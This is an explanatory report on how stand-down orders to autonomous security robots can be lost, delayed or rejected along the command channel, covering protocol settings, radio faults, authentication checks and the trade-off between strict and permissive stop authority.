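# Stop orders that never reach an autonomous security robot

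## What a stand-down order is and the path it travels

An autonomous security robot patrols a site with cameras and other sensors and alerts people when it detects something out of place. These robots may roll, walk on four legs or fly. They steer themselves, but people remotely choose their routes, send them to check alarms and sometimes tell them to stop. A stand-down order, or stop order, is an instruction to stop the current task and stay inactive until someone releases the robot.

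A stand-down order is a message sent by a person at a screen or by a program. It passes through software, a network and a radio link before it reaches the part of the robot that acts on it. This route is the command channel. A fault anywhere along it can leave the robot moving among people who believe it has stopped, even if the robot would have followed the order at once.

### Security robots at work

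Companies now pay for such patrols, though much of the public information about them comes from the vendors. Asylon, a Philadelphia company, equips Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot for security work and pairs it with drones. *Biggest robot security deal ever?* (Koetsier, 2026), an interview with Asylon's chief executive, reports more than 50 robots in the United States and a five-year, $17 million contract with the guarding company Securitas. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that the contract covers 26 robotic systems for one American infrastructure organisation.

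*Prioritizing Patrols*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, gives a customer's account of patrols at the Rhode Island campus of Citizens Bank, where Asylon's robot dog and drone take turns patrolling for roughly 16 hours a day. The property includes sports fields open to the public. Logistics firms buy patrol robots too. SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD Builds ROAMEO Presence With Third Order From Logistics Client* (2026) reports a vendor's announcement that one such firm has ordered its third autonomous patrol vehicle. In *The future of autonomous security*, Hughes (2026), who manages a company that supplies patrol robots, lists warehouses and distribution centres first among suitable sites.

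Security robots usually detect problems and leave the decisions to people. Asylon's web page *Robotic Security Operations Center* advertises a remote centre where staff watch the robots around the clock, pilot them and intervene. When the robot at Citizens Bank detects a propped door, an Asylon analyst calls the bank's control room, and the bank's staff decide whether to send a guard. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal* describes a simpler arrangement, on trial since June 2026, in which the robot alerts a controller who can send the nearest guard. In IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta*, the founder of the robot firm Undaunted says there is a person behind every one of its machines. WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* reports that apartment communities own and operate some Undaunted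 robots, and that county police can look through those robots' cameras only during qualifying incidents.

The people walking near a robot, the people watching it and the people able to command it may work for different organisations. A guard at Citizens Bank who wanted the robot dog to halt would presumably have to contact the bank's control room, which would have to contact Asylon, before anyone sent the robot a command.

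The control centre is the central system and staff that assign tasks to the robots and issue stop orders. The supervisor is the person who watches the robots and intervenes, usually from a distance. The patent *Latency Control in Human Operated Mobile Robot* (Deyle, Schluntz and Badger, 2022) describes indoor patrol robots that receive instructions and patrol routes and send back video, positions and sensor data. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project with the robot maker Knightscope, describes this two-way exchange from the officer's side. The officer picks a mission plan, the system redirects the robot when it detects an anomaly, and the officer presses "Dismiss" to send the robot back on patrol.

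Orders can come from programs as well as people. In a press release for its Recon robot, Rhombus (2026) says that events can dispatch a robot automatically and that staff can control several robots from one console. The vendors' accounts focus on detection and dispatch, and leave out how a stop order reaches the robot and how often one fails.

### Six robots and one order

The example here is an invented warehouse site with guards on foot and six patrol robots, numbered 1 to 6. Each robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, slightly faster than the three miles per hour (about 1.3 metres per second) that *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) gave for office patrol robots. One wireless network covers the whole site, and one supervisor watches all six robots from the control centre.

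A guard radios that she is about to enter the area robot 4 is patrolling. The supervisor orders robot 4 to stand down and leaves the other five at work. If the order does not get through, robot 4 can cover 15 metres in the next ten seconds and 90 metres in the next minute.

### From the click to the confirmation

The order must pass through seven stages. The supervisor issues it, the central system routes it, the network transmits it, the robot receives it, accepts it and carries it out, and a report comes back to confirm it.

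VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, lays out the steps in detail for robots that transport materials. This public specification comes from the German car industry's association, VDA, and the engineering association VDMA. Its use is voluntary, and VDA states that nobody should treat it as a safety standard. A given security robot may well use something else. But VDA 5050 deals with a problem the supervisor shares, which is getting orders from a central system to moving machines over an imperfect wireless network, so the six robots can use its rules.

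The effect of the supervisor's click depends on which command it sends. Under VDA 5050, the control centre can pause a robot, which keeps its current order for later, or send an action called cancelOrder, which ends the order and leaves the robot idle and ready for a new one. Cancelling the order is therefore not enough to stand robot 4 down. If a camera alarm triggers an automatic dispatch half a minute later, the robot will set off again, even though every component has worked as designed. The control centre has to cancel the current task and also block new ones.

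Next, the central system turns "robot 4" into an address, which under VDA 5050 normally contains the manufacturer's name and the robot's serial number. If the serial number is wrong, a valid order goes to robot 5 instead. The system hands the order to a broker, a program that passes messages to the machines that have subscribed to them, and the order then goes out by radio. VDA prescribes "best effort" delivery for orders and for immediate actions such as a cancellation, so the sender transmits the message once and does not check that it arrived. VDA calls the cancellation procedure unreliable because of these limits. A robot that has completely lost its connection keeps its existing order and drives on to the last point that the control centre has released.

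If the message reaches robot 4, the robot has to list the cancellation and its progress in its status reports. Acceptance is a separate step, which happens when the robot has checked an order and decides to act on it. If the cancellation names a different order from the one robot 4 is working on, perhaps because a new patrol began a moment earlier, the robot reports the cancellation as failed, adds a warning and continues with its current order.

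A robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible after accepting the cancellation. A robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next feasible node, a defined point on its route. With nodes 30 metres apart, that could take 20 seconds at the example's speed. While the robot is still moving or completing an action it cannot interrupt, it reports the cancellation as "running". It reports "finished" only when all movement and actions have ended. These reports are acknowledgements, messages showing that the robot has received, accepted or carried out an order. They are sent with the same best-effort delivery as the order itself.

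The supervisor's knowledge depends on the last stage that the process completed:

| Last stage completed | What the supervisor knows |
|---|---|
| Issued | That he gave the order. A badly designed screen may already show robot 4 as stopped. |
| Routed | At most, that the central system passed the order on. An error in the address stays hidden. |
| Transmitted | At most, that the order went out. Robot 4 has not answered. |
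| Received | That the order arrived, if a status report gets back. A rejection may appear as a warning. |
| Accepted | That robot 4 is due to stop, if a report gets back. It may still be moving. |
| Carried out | Nothing new. Robot 4 is standing still, but the screen shows an earlier report. |
| Confirmed | That robot 4 reported itself stopped at a certain moment. |

### Four ways it can turn out

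Four outcomes matter to the guard. In the first, the order never arrives, so Robot 4 continues its patrol and the supervisor gets no answer. A heartbeat, a short message that the robot sends at fixed intervals, could show him whether the link is working, but a working link does not prove that a particular order arrived.

In the second case, the order arrived and the robot rejected it. Robot 4 is just as dangerous to the guard as before, but it can report the rejection, and the supervisor can then act. Whether he notices the report depends largely on how the control centre displays it. VDA 5050 classes a cancellation that matches no active order as a warning, a level below critical, which a supervisor could easily miss on a busy screen.

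The confirmation can also be lost after robot 4 obeys. The guard is then safe, but the supervisor can't distinguish this from an order that never arrived. He should treat it as one, keep the guard out and send someone to look, even though the trip will sometimes be unnecessary.

The worst case is when the system reports a robot as stopped while it is still moving, because the supervisor will then tell the guard that she can go in. This could happen if the control centre changes the status as soon as it sends the order, or if a program between the control centre and the robot confirms the order on the robot's behalf. The status could also become outdated if robot 4 stops, confirms, and then starts a new task while the screen still shows it as stopped.

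If a machine receives a valid order and can carry it out but refuses, the problem is different, and better communication would not solve it.

### Software stops, protective stops and the button

The supervisor's order is a software stop. *Types of stop*, by MiR, a maker of transport robots for factories and warehouses, calls this a normal stop. It happens when someone presses Stop on the control panel, a step in the robot's mission halts it, or a user switches it to "paused". The robot's moving parts stay connected to power during the stop.

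A protective stop occurs automatically when the robot's laser scanner detects an object inside a set zone around the machine, or when the safety system detects a fault. This is the guard's main protection if the order fails, since robot 4 should halt in front of her without a message from the control centre. It does not replace the order, though. A MiR robot resumes two seconds after the object leaves the zone, so a guard who steps aside is again sharing the aisle with a robot on patrol. *Safety*, Clearpath Robotics' manual for outdoor vehicles, also warns that obstacle detection may not work properly in snow, rain or fog, and that it is switched off while a vehicle docks.

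A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a physical button. On MiR's robots, this turns off electronic switches inside the machine, which cuts power to all moving parts. A person then has to release the button and press Restart before the robot can move again. The button on the robot acts through the machine's own circuits, so it needs no address, broker or radio signal, and the robot does not first check the request against its current order.

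Clearpath Robotics says its navigation software keeps driving the vehicle if the WiFi drops out, and the operator's web page may then be unable to issue a stop command. The company wants a trained operator to watch the vehicle at all times and use a wireless emergency stop device if the vehicle behaves dangerously. Unlike the button on the robot, that device still depends on a radio signal.

The button helps only if someone knows the robot needs stopping and can reach it while it moves at walking pace. A guard who has heard over the radio that robot 4 is standing down has no reason to go near it. MiR also tells customers to keep the button for emergencies, because heavy use can make it fail, and to stop the robot through its software interface at other times. A guard about to walk into an aisle is not yet an emergency, so a supervisor who relies on the network is following the manufacturer's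 advice.

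## How a stop message is lost before it reaches the robot

A stop order for robot 4 can be lost because of a damaged message, a gap in radio coverage or a setting that a developer chose years earlier. In each case, the supervisor may get no answer.

### Eight transmission faults

IEC 61784-3, an international standard for safety messages on industrial networks, lists eight faults that can affect a message on its way. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a specification for connecting industrial machines, matches each fault with the measures that detect it. There are four such measures:

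- a running number in every message
- a timeout, which is the longest silence a machine tolerates before it treats the link as lost, combined with an acknowledgement of receipt
- identifiers for the sender
- a checksum, a value calculated from the message's contents that lets the receiver notice damage

| Fault | What it could do to the order for robot 4 | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Part of the message changes on the way, and "stop" becomes unreadable. | Checksum |
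| Unintended repetition | An old message arrives again. A second "stop" does no harm, but a second "resume" sets robot 4 moving. | Running number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | A patrol order sent before the stop arrives after it, and robot 4 sets off again. | Running number |
| Loss | The order never arrives. Robot 4 continues its patrol. | Running number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | The order arrives ten seconds late, when robot 4 has travelled another 15 metres. | Timeout |
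| Insertion | A stray message from an unexpected source, such as a test program, releases robot 4. | Running number |
| Masquerade | A false "resume" appears to come from the control centre. | Running number, sender identifiers, checksum |
| Wrong address | Robot 5 stops and robot 4 continues. | Sender identifiers |

Under the OPC Foundation rules, the receiver discards every faulty message, so a corrupted stop order has the same result as a lost one. Discarding makes sense for most messages, because a robot should not act on a garbled instruction to drive, but discarding a stop order leaves the robot moving. The rules deal with this by making the receiver respond to the faults. It repeats its request if errors are rare, but if they become too frequent, it replaces the values it receives with preset fail-safe ones, which for a patrol robot could mean a command to halt.

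A receiver can detect a gap in the running numbers only when a later message arrives. If a stop order is lost and the supervisor sends nothing after it, robot 4 has no gap to detect. The robot can detect the loss only if messages are sent regularly and it has a timeout for when one doesn't arrive.

IEC 61784-3 follows the black channel approach, in which the safety measures work from end to end and do not depend on the network in between (iTeh, *IEC 61784-3:2021*). This suits a warehouse, where nobody can guarantee that every access point and cable is reliable. But the supervisor's order is an ordinary software stop, and the company that built robot 4 may not have applied any of these measures to it.

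### Dead zones, handovers and crowded channels

The simplest cause of loss is distance. *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* (2025) describes a simulation in which a device more than 51.45 metres from its access point could no longer receive the access point's announcement signals, and no data passed in either direction. The simulation left out walls and other obstacles, and metal racking could presumably create dead zones much closer to the access point.

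Arendt, Böcker and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Future Industrial Connectivity*, measured radio coverage in a working Miele washing-machine factory, where five driverless vehicles carry parts between production steps. Four stayed inside the area the network was designed for and had a good signal all day. The fifth worked in an adjacent area and sometimes reached places where a Wi-Fi connection was not guaranteed. A patrol robot is probably more like the fifth vehicle, since its job takes it to back corners and loading yards. Tian, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *MoRoCo*, point out that where there is no fixed network, an operator may know nothing of a robot team's progress until a robot comes back into range.

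Even with full coverage, a moving robot has to switch from one access point to the next, which engineers call a handover. With Wi-Fi, the robot decides when to switch. It scans for other access points, proves its identity to the one it has chosen, registers with it and agrees on encryption. Some data can still get through during the scan if the old connection is merely weak, but if the robot has already lost that connection, nothing gets through until it has joined a new access point.

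Fink, Mogensen and colleagues (2021) timed these steps in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Enterprise Wi-Fi for IIoT Applications Requiring Mobility*. They put a Wi-Fi 6 device on a MiR transport robot and drove it at up to 1.5 metres per second, which is also robot 4's speed, around an industrial laboratory with three access points. Switching access points blocked all data for about 55 milliseconds. Scanning took far longer, up to about a second, partly because the device searched 38 channels by default when only three were in use. The researchers estimated that an untuned handover, including the scan, disturbed the link for about 520 milliseconds.

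Robot 4 travels about 80 centimetres in 520 milliseconds, so a delay of that length would rarely matter to a guard who is still approaching the area. Losing the message matters much more, and in these tests that happened mainly during handovers. If the supervisor presses the button during one and the system sends the order only once, robot 4 may never get it.

Wireless emergency stops also have to reconnect when they move between areas. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) built a portable stop switch for use across several production cells. They tested it in a laboratory over cables, weakening the signal by adjustable amounts to imitate distance. With a strong signal, the switch reconnected in about half a second every time. At the weakest signal that still allowed a connection, it took 2.9 seconds on average and 5.9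 seconds at worst. Robot 4 could travel nearly nine metres in 5.9 seconds. The researchers did not test handovers between two cells at that signal strength because the handovers would have taken unreasonably long.

Other traffic on the same channel also causes loss. A Wi-Fi device listens until the channel is quiet, waits a random time and then transmits. After each collision, it chooses from a longer range of waiting times. Arendt and colleagues used 16 fixed devices to load the factory's Wi-Fi while a vehicle sent test messages to a central server and waited for replies. When the load was 20% of capacity, every message got through. At 50%, 0.002% of messages were lost. At 90%, 0.3% were lost and the average round trip took more than 100 milliseconds. Six patrol robots streaming video would add to this kind of load, perhaps most during an alarm.

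Some of these collisions occur because two robots on opposite sides of an access point can both reach it but cannot detect each other's signals, so each finds the channel quiet and transmits. *On the Suitability of Wi-Fi for Interconnecting Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments* describes how this makes messages sent to the access point collide much more often. Robot 4's reports would therefore collide more often than the order itself. The robot could stop as instructed while the supervisor waits for a confirmation that has collided with robot 5's video.

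A private 5G network avoids much of this by giving each device its own time to transmit. Arendt and colleagues lost no test messages on 5G at any of the three loads. However, their vehicles had to switch between Wi-Fi access points on different channels, while the 5G antennas did not use separate channels. Measurements in a university building, published in *TARMM* (2026), show that handovers on 5G can also cause brief but severe delays and lost messages. Replacing Wi-Fi with 5G would help robot 4 on a crowded channel, but messages could still be delayed or lost when it moves between cells.

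Industrial equipment can interfere with radio signals too. *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks* (2022) reports six-day tests in a plant full of robotic cells, where sparks from welding guns caused much of the interference. On one Wi-Fi channel, the longest delay exceeded 2.9 seconds, and 0.026% of messages never arrived despite automatic retransmission. At ten messages a second, that is roughly 1,350 lost messages in six days.

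Deliberate jamming can keep a link down for much longer. In *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, Romaniak and Levus simulated military supply robots on links with interruptions of 5 to 10 seconds and random losses of up to 30%. With a conventional design, 45% of commands were lost or expired before the robot could use them. A second design stored commands on the robot, switched to autonomous operation when the link failed, and sent critical commands at the highest delivery level available, but 8% of commands were still lost or expired. A warehouse is a much easier environment than a battlefield, but someone breaking into one has an obvious reason to interfere with its security robots.

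### Orders posted to a channel

Radio faults are temporary, but software can lose a stop order even when the radio signal is perfect, because of the way many robot systems exchange messages.

In publish-and-subscribe messaging, a sender posts each message to a named channel, called a topic, and every program that has subscribed to the topic gets a copy. The control centre might post its stop order to a topic named "robot 4/orders". The control centre does not need to know which programs are subscribed, so a company can add another robot or control screen without changing the existing programs. For the same reason, the control centre can post an order successfully even when no program is there to receive it.

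Two such systems are common in robotics. MQTT, the protocol that VDA 5050 uses, passes every message through a broker. In ROS 2, an open-source framework for robot software, programs find one another and connect directly. Both offer "quality of service" settings that determine how much the system does to deliver a message.

MQTT has three delivery levels. Levels 1 and 2 require the receiver to acknowledge a message, but level 0 requires no response, according to the specification from OASIS, the standards body that publishes MQTT. Cybus' *VDA 5050 AGV Integration* explains that VDA 5050's best-effort delivery uses level 0 and that the broker keeps no copy of an order for later.

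A higher level covers only one leg of the journey at a time. When the control centre posts a stop order at level 1, the acknowledgement comes from the broker and does not confirm that the robot received the order. If no robot has subscribed to the topic, the OASIS specification allows the broker to answer "No matching subscribers", but it also allows a plain "Success". A control screen that relies on that answer could mark the order as delivered while robot 4 is switched off. The leg from the broker to the robot has its own setting. *Operational behavior*, part of Solace's documentation for its broker, shows that a message posted at level 1 goes out at level 0 if the robot subscribed at level 0. The developers of the control centre may therefore believe they have chosen acknowledged delivery when the radio link to the robot, the last and least reliable leg, does not have it.

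A robot can miss a stop order by connecting after it was sent. Suppose robot 4 restarts after a software fault and reconnects five seconds after the supervisor's order. It receives the order only if something stored a copy. The default settings in ROS 2 are "reliable", which makes the sender retry, and "volatile", which makes it keep nothing for subscribers that join later. With these defaults, robot 4 misses the order even though one of the settings is called "reliable". If its software then resumes the interrupted patrol, the robot drives towards the guard. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* describes an alternative to "volatile" called "transient local", in which the sender stores messages for subscribers that join later.

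MQTT can lose a stop order in the same way. Under Solace's *Mandatory normative statements*, the broker stores messages sent at quality-of-service level 1 or 2 for a disconnected robot only if the robot's earlier connection asked it to preserve the session. If the robot asked for a clean session, the broker discards any messages it had stored. Solace does not queue level 0 messages for disconnected robots. Version 5.0 of the protocol, described in Solace's *Summary of new features in MQTT v5.0*, lets developers set expiry times for sessions and individual messages, so a stored order can also expire before the robot reconnects.

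Storing every message would create a different danger. The ROS 2 documentation recommends "volatile" for requests to a program because a program that restarts might otherwise act on outdated ones. Robot 4, for example, should not come back to a stored "resume patrol" from before the stop. A stop order should wait for the robot until someone releases the stop, while an order to drive should expire quickly, so one topic with one setting cannot handle both correctly.

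A stop message can be lost when the sender's and subscriber's settings do not match. In ROS 2, a subscriber requests a minimum quality of service and a sender offers a maximum. If the request is stricter than the offer, the two do not connect and the message is not delivered.

Robot 4 would receive no stop orders if the control centre sent everything as best effort and the robot accepted only reliable delivery on that topic. Its developers might choose that setting because stop orders matter, but the robot would receive most of the orders if it accepted best effort. Mismatched storage settings have the same effect: a robot that requests "transient local" from a sender offering "volatile" receives no messages, not even new ones. MQTT still delivers messages when the two sides set different delivery levels, using the lower of the two.

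Each program in this example works as written and would pass a test on its own. ROS 2 can raise an event on either side when it finds incompatible settings, and another when a subscriber connects or disconnects. But a developer has to write the code that reacts to these events, and someone has to decide that a missing subscriber for stop orders should trigger an alarm. Teams used to ROS 1 may not expect the problem, because ROS 1 connects any sender and subscriber with the same topic and message type.

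A mismatch is also the easiest of the three losses to find. It blocks every order, so sending each robot one real stop order would reveal it. The test would have to be repeated after each software update, since an update to either side can change a setting. A robot that misses an order because it restarted at the wrong moment may still pass this test many times.

### Five attempts and forty seconds

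A common response to unreliable delivery is to send the stop order several times. How much that helps depends on whether the attempts fail independently.

Suppose each message has a 2% chance of being lost and losses are independent. The chance that all five attempts to send a stop order fail is then 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. A supervisor could send an order every minute, with five attempts each, for centuries before expecting one to fail.

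Suppose the warehouse has two floors and robot 4 rides a lift for 40 seconds without any signal. The control centre sends the stop order once a second, five times, and then stops. The lift's metal walls block all five copies, and would block all 40 if it sent one every second of the ride. While the doors are shut, robot 4 is no danger to anyone outside. When they open, perhaps on the floor where the guard is walking, the robot drives out on a patrol that the supervisor has already cancelled.

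Robot 4's average loss would also be 2% if it lost its signal during one 40-second lift ride every 2,000 seconds, or a little over half an hour, and received everything otherwise. Suppose an order is sent at a random moment and attempted five times, one second apart. All five attempts fail if the first falls within the first 36 seconds of the ride. That happens 1.8% of the time, or about once in 56 orders, which is more than five million times the probability in the first calculation.

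If the attempts were more than ten seconds apart, at least one would fall outside the lift ride. But if a single message was lost by chance, robot 4 would drive on for at least 15 metres before the next attempt. Repeating the order every second until the robot acknowledges it avoids that compromise, but robot 4 still can't receive the order until the lift doors open.

Earlier calculations for IEC 61784-3 assumed that each bit in a message was damaged independently. iTeh's *IEC 61784-3:2021/AMD1:2024* describes an amendment with a new model, in which one fault can damage several neighbouring bits, because that is closer to what happens on real networks.

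Message losses also cluster on a moving robot, though on a smaller scale than in the lift. Fink and colleagues lost no messages while their robot stood still or drove within range of a single access point. When it moved between access points, average losses were between 0.04% and 0.12%. If those losses were independent, all five attempts to send an order would fail about twice in a quadrillion sets of five at the higher rate. But the losses came mainly during handovers from one access point to another, which occurred about every two minutes. Five copies of an order sent 50 milliseconds apart, the interval between the researchers' test messages, could all fall within one half-second handover.

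These tests took place in areas that the access points covered, so they are good evidence about handovers but not about lifts, stairwells or far corners. The 40-second lift ride is an assumption. Romaniak and Levus acknowledge a similar limitation in their results, since their simulation does not fully capture losses that come in bursts. Finding the real figure for a given warehouse would require driving a robot along its patrol routes and recording every loss of contact.

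An average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a stop order will get through, and the number of consecutive failures is more useful. In the simulated factory in *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026), a vehicle stops when three position updates in a row fail to arrive, however good the link has been over the day. For robot 4, the most useful figures are the length and location of the longest gap in the connection along its route. A site with 0.1% average loss could still have one 40-second gap at the lift that the guards use.

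## Why a robot may reject a genuine stop order

A robot can still reject a stop order that reaches it over the network. Before acting on the order, robot 4 may check whether it is the intended recipient, whether the sender is genuine and authorized to give the order, whether the order is recent, and whether it fits what the robot is doing. These checks block mistaken orders and intruders, but a genuine order from the supervisor can fail any of them.

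### Tokens, certificates and keys

A robot may reject a stop order even when it is sent to the correct address. When a program logs in to Spot, the robot issues a token, a piece of data that the program attaches to later commands as proof of the login. According to a white paper from Boston Dynamics, a token works only on the robot that issued it. If a control program sent robot 4 an order with robot 5's token by mistake, robot 4 would reject the order.

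Many systems identify computers by certificates, files that prove a computer's identity until a set date. VDA describes robots that use them to connect to the broker. If robot 4's certificate has expired when the robot next reconnects, the broker can refuse the connection, and the robot gets no orders. The control centre can tell a robot to download a new certificate, but that command travels over the same connection, so it has to arrive before the old certificate expires. If a company set up all six robots on the same day, all six certificates may expire at the same time.

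A valid certificate secures only the link to the broker. VDA notes that the robot cannot verify who sent an immediate action such as a cancellation, so any program with access to the broker could halt the robot.

MAVLink, a message format for drones and other unmanned vehicles, uses a signature to check each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains that the sender and the vehicle share a secret key. The sender runs the message and the key through a standard calculation and attaches the first 48 bits of the result as the signature. The vehicle repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the results differ. A random guess at the signature would succeed about once in 281 trillion attempts.

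If the signing key changes at only one end, the robot will reject every genuine order as forged. *MAVLink Message Signing*, a manual page for the open-source autopilot PX4, says that PX4 accepts a new key only over a USB cable, so that nobody can change it remotely. If the six patrol robots worked this way, a technician would have to visit each one. If he missed robot 4, it would reject everything the control centre signed with the new key. PX4 always accepts three kinds of safety-related message without a signature (radio status, nearby air traffic and collision warnings), but stop commands are not among them.

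### Logins and sole control

A genuine sender may still lack permission to command the robot. If staff log in through a central server and that server is down, a supervisor whose session has just ended cannot send a stop order. Spot does not need such a server, because each robot stores its own accounts and issues its own tokens. However, it allows only six login attempts per account per minute. A program that keeps retrying an old password could use up those attempts and prevent a supervisor from logging in to the same account.

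A robot may also reject a stop order because another program is in control of it. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that only one program at a time can hold the "lease" on Spot, which is the right to command it. The robot numbers its leases and rejects any command that carries an older one. In the company's example, an application takes over from the handheld tablet, and the robot then rejects a command from the tablet.

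The rule prevents two programs from steering one robot in different directions. But if an automatic dispatch program holds robot 4's lease when the guard radios in, the robot will reject an ordinary stop command from the supervisor. Spot's reply identifies the current leaseholder, so the supervisor can find out what went wrong. He can then take the lease by force, though Boston Dynamics intends this option only for a person who knows what he is taking control from. DroneDeploy, whose software can control Spot, builds this forced takeover into its "acquire" command. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to read the error, take the lease and repeat the order, robot 4 travels another 30 metres.

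### Wrong clocks

Robots check the age of an order partly so that nobody can record a message and send it again later. Every signed MAVLink message carries a timestamp. The vehicle discards a message if its timestamp is earlier than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the vehicle's own clock. A control computer whose clock is two minutes slow therefore cannot stop robot 4, even though its signatures are correct.

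A fast clock can cause the same problem. When a robot accepts a signed message with a timestamp ahead of its own clock, it moves its clock forward to match. Suppose the main control computer's clock is five minutes fast, and the computer then breaks down. The backup computer has the right time, but robot 4's clock is still five minutes fast, so it treats the backup's stop order as five minutes old and discards it.

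Clock errors can also make the check too loose. PX4's manual says that a vehicle typically restarts with an old timestamp after someone pulls out its battery, because it saves the current one only during a proper shutdown. The vehicle might then accept an old recording of a "resume" order.

### Modes that ignore the control centre

Some orders fail because of the mode the robot is in. Under VDA 5050, the control centre may not send orders or actions to a robot that is starting up, in service or under manual control. In "intervened" mode, a person on site can steer the robot, and the control centre may send no immediate action except a cancellation.

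Suppose a technician switches robot 4 to "intervened" to move it away from a door. The guard calls, and the supervisor tries to pause the robot, but this mode does not allow pausing. When the technician switches it back to automatic, robot 4 continues its patrol, as the specification requires. Cancelling would have ended the patrol. Pausing and cancelling both normally stop a robot, so the supervisor may never have had to learn the difference.

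A hibernating robot stands still and responds only to a wake-up command, so it ignores a stop order. This is harmless until the robot wakes, and VDA allows it to wake by itself at a set time. After waking, Robot 4 has no record of the supervisor's order and can accept the next patrol.

### The false stop signals on Polish railways

A company could avoid most of these rejections by letting its robots accept a stop order from anyone, but outsiders could then halt the fleet. In August 2023, outsiders halted trains in Poland using the "radio-stop" signal, which Polish railways use to stop trains remotely in an emergency.

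A false signal stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin at about 23:30 on the first night, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Over that weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Polskie Radio's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that they stopped another 25 the following Tuesday.

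Police arrested two men aged 24 and 29, one of them a police officer. They are accused of sending the signal three times on the Sunday morning, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), which also cites a cybersecurity website's view that the incidents were most likely a prank. Radio Gdańsk reported that a government official said there was no concrete evidence of a link to Russian intelligence.

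The president of PKP PLK, which runs the rail network, acknowledged that an unauthorised person could technically send the signal over the analogue radio system. He promised to speed up the switch to digital equipment, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*. The misuse continued after that summer. Poland's internal security agency reported the arrest of a man in Lower Silesia, where incidents had been occurring since March 2024 (ABW, *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*). In January 2025, the infrastructure ministry was still answering questions in parliament about unauthorised use of the signal (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025).

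The railway let the trains stop and checked afterwards. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, PKP PLK's president says that the dispatcher and the driver immediately contact each other to check whether the signal came from that area. If it did not, the trains move on within a few minutes. He also says that the false signals do not affect safety, but PKP PLK has an interest in reassuring passengers, and the security agency calls the incidents in Lower Silesia dangerous. Still, a false stop mainly causes delays, which are less serious than the collision that could follow if a train ignored a real stop signal.

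### Less authority to stop than to start

The same reasoning suggests that stopping a robot should need less authority than starting it. How well this works depends on the order:

| Order | If robots reject a genuine one | If robots accept a forged one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop robot 4 | The guard may meet a moving robot. | One area has no patrol until someone checks. |
| Stop all six robots | Guards anywhere on the site may meet a moving robot. | The whole site has no patrol, perhaps during a break-in. |
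| Release robot 4 | The robot stands idle for longer. | The robot moves among people who believe it has stopped. |

Spot has an optional software stop that works this way. A company registers one or more programs that must check in regularly, as Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains. The motors can have power only while all of these programs allow it, so any one of them can stop the robot. If the supervisor's console and the dispatch program were both registered for robot 4, the supervisor could stop the robot even while the dispatch program held the lease. The dispatch program could not cancel his stop by clearing its own.

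The proposal works best when a halted robot is harmless and staff can quickly check whether the stop was genuine. But stopping can itself cause harm. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops to the ground if its motors lose power abruptly, and recommends a stop that lets it sit first. A forged order to cut power could make the robot fall on stairs or beside a person, so the stop that needs the least authority should be the gentlest.

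An intruder could do more harm by stopping the whole fleet. Suppose someone breaks into the warehouse at night and halts all six robots. The guards lose their moving cameras just when they need to know where the intruder is, and a guard might walk into an aisle that robot 4 would have checked first. Strict checks do not remove this risk entirely, since an intruder might jam the radio link instead.

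Suppose the supervisor gives 1,000 stop orders a year and strict checks wrongly reject 0.5% of them, or five. Suppose also that looser checks would prevent those five rejections but let in one forged stop a year. The strict checks are then worth having only if one forged stop does more than five times as much harm as one blocked stop. That seems unlikely if the forged order halts only robot 4 on a quiet night, but it could easily be true if the order halts all six robots during a break-in, which is when an intruder would choose to send it.

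### Separate stop keys and a harder release

A company can use a separate key that signs only stop orders. MAVLink allows a vehicle to hold several keys, although its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link. Guards could carry the stop key on their handsets, and it could stay the same when the company changes the main key, so a missed key update would no longer block a stop. Someone who stole a handset could halt robots but not drive them. To limit the damage, each handset could be restricted to stopping the nearest robot, while a stop for the whole site would need the supervisor's key. An EU rule requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units, and separate keys fit that rule better than an open stop does.

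Because the robot holds the stop key, it can check an order's signature without contacting a login server, but a wrong clock could still make it reject the order. The robot could accept any correctly signed stop order regardless of its timestamp, but then anyone who had recorded one could halt the robot repeatedly until the company changed the key. That risk may be acceptable for a single robot if staff investigate every unexpected stop.

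Releasing the robot should require more authority than stopping it. VDA 5050 lets a company configure a robot so that a remote "resume" restarts it even after someone has paused it with a button on the machine. If a guard paused robot 4 that way, someone in the control centre could press "resume" and the robot would drive off. Requiring the guard's confirmation as well would prevent this.

The right to change the stop settings needs the same protection. On Spot, a new software-stop configuration cuts motor power and erases the list of registered programs. Whoever sets it up could leave the supervisor's console off the new list, and the supervisor would then have no control over releasing the stop. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that the company's software changes the configuration only when necessary, and that customers can block such changes.

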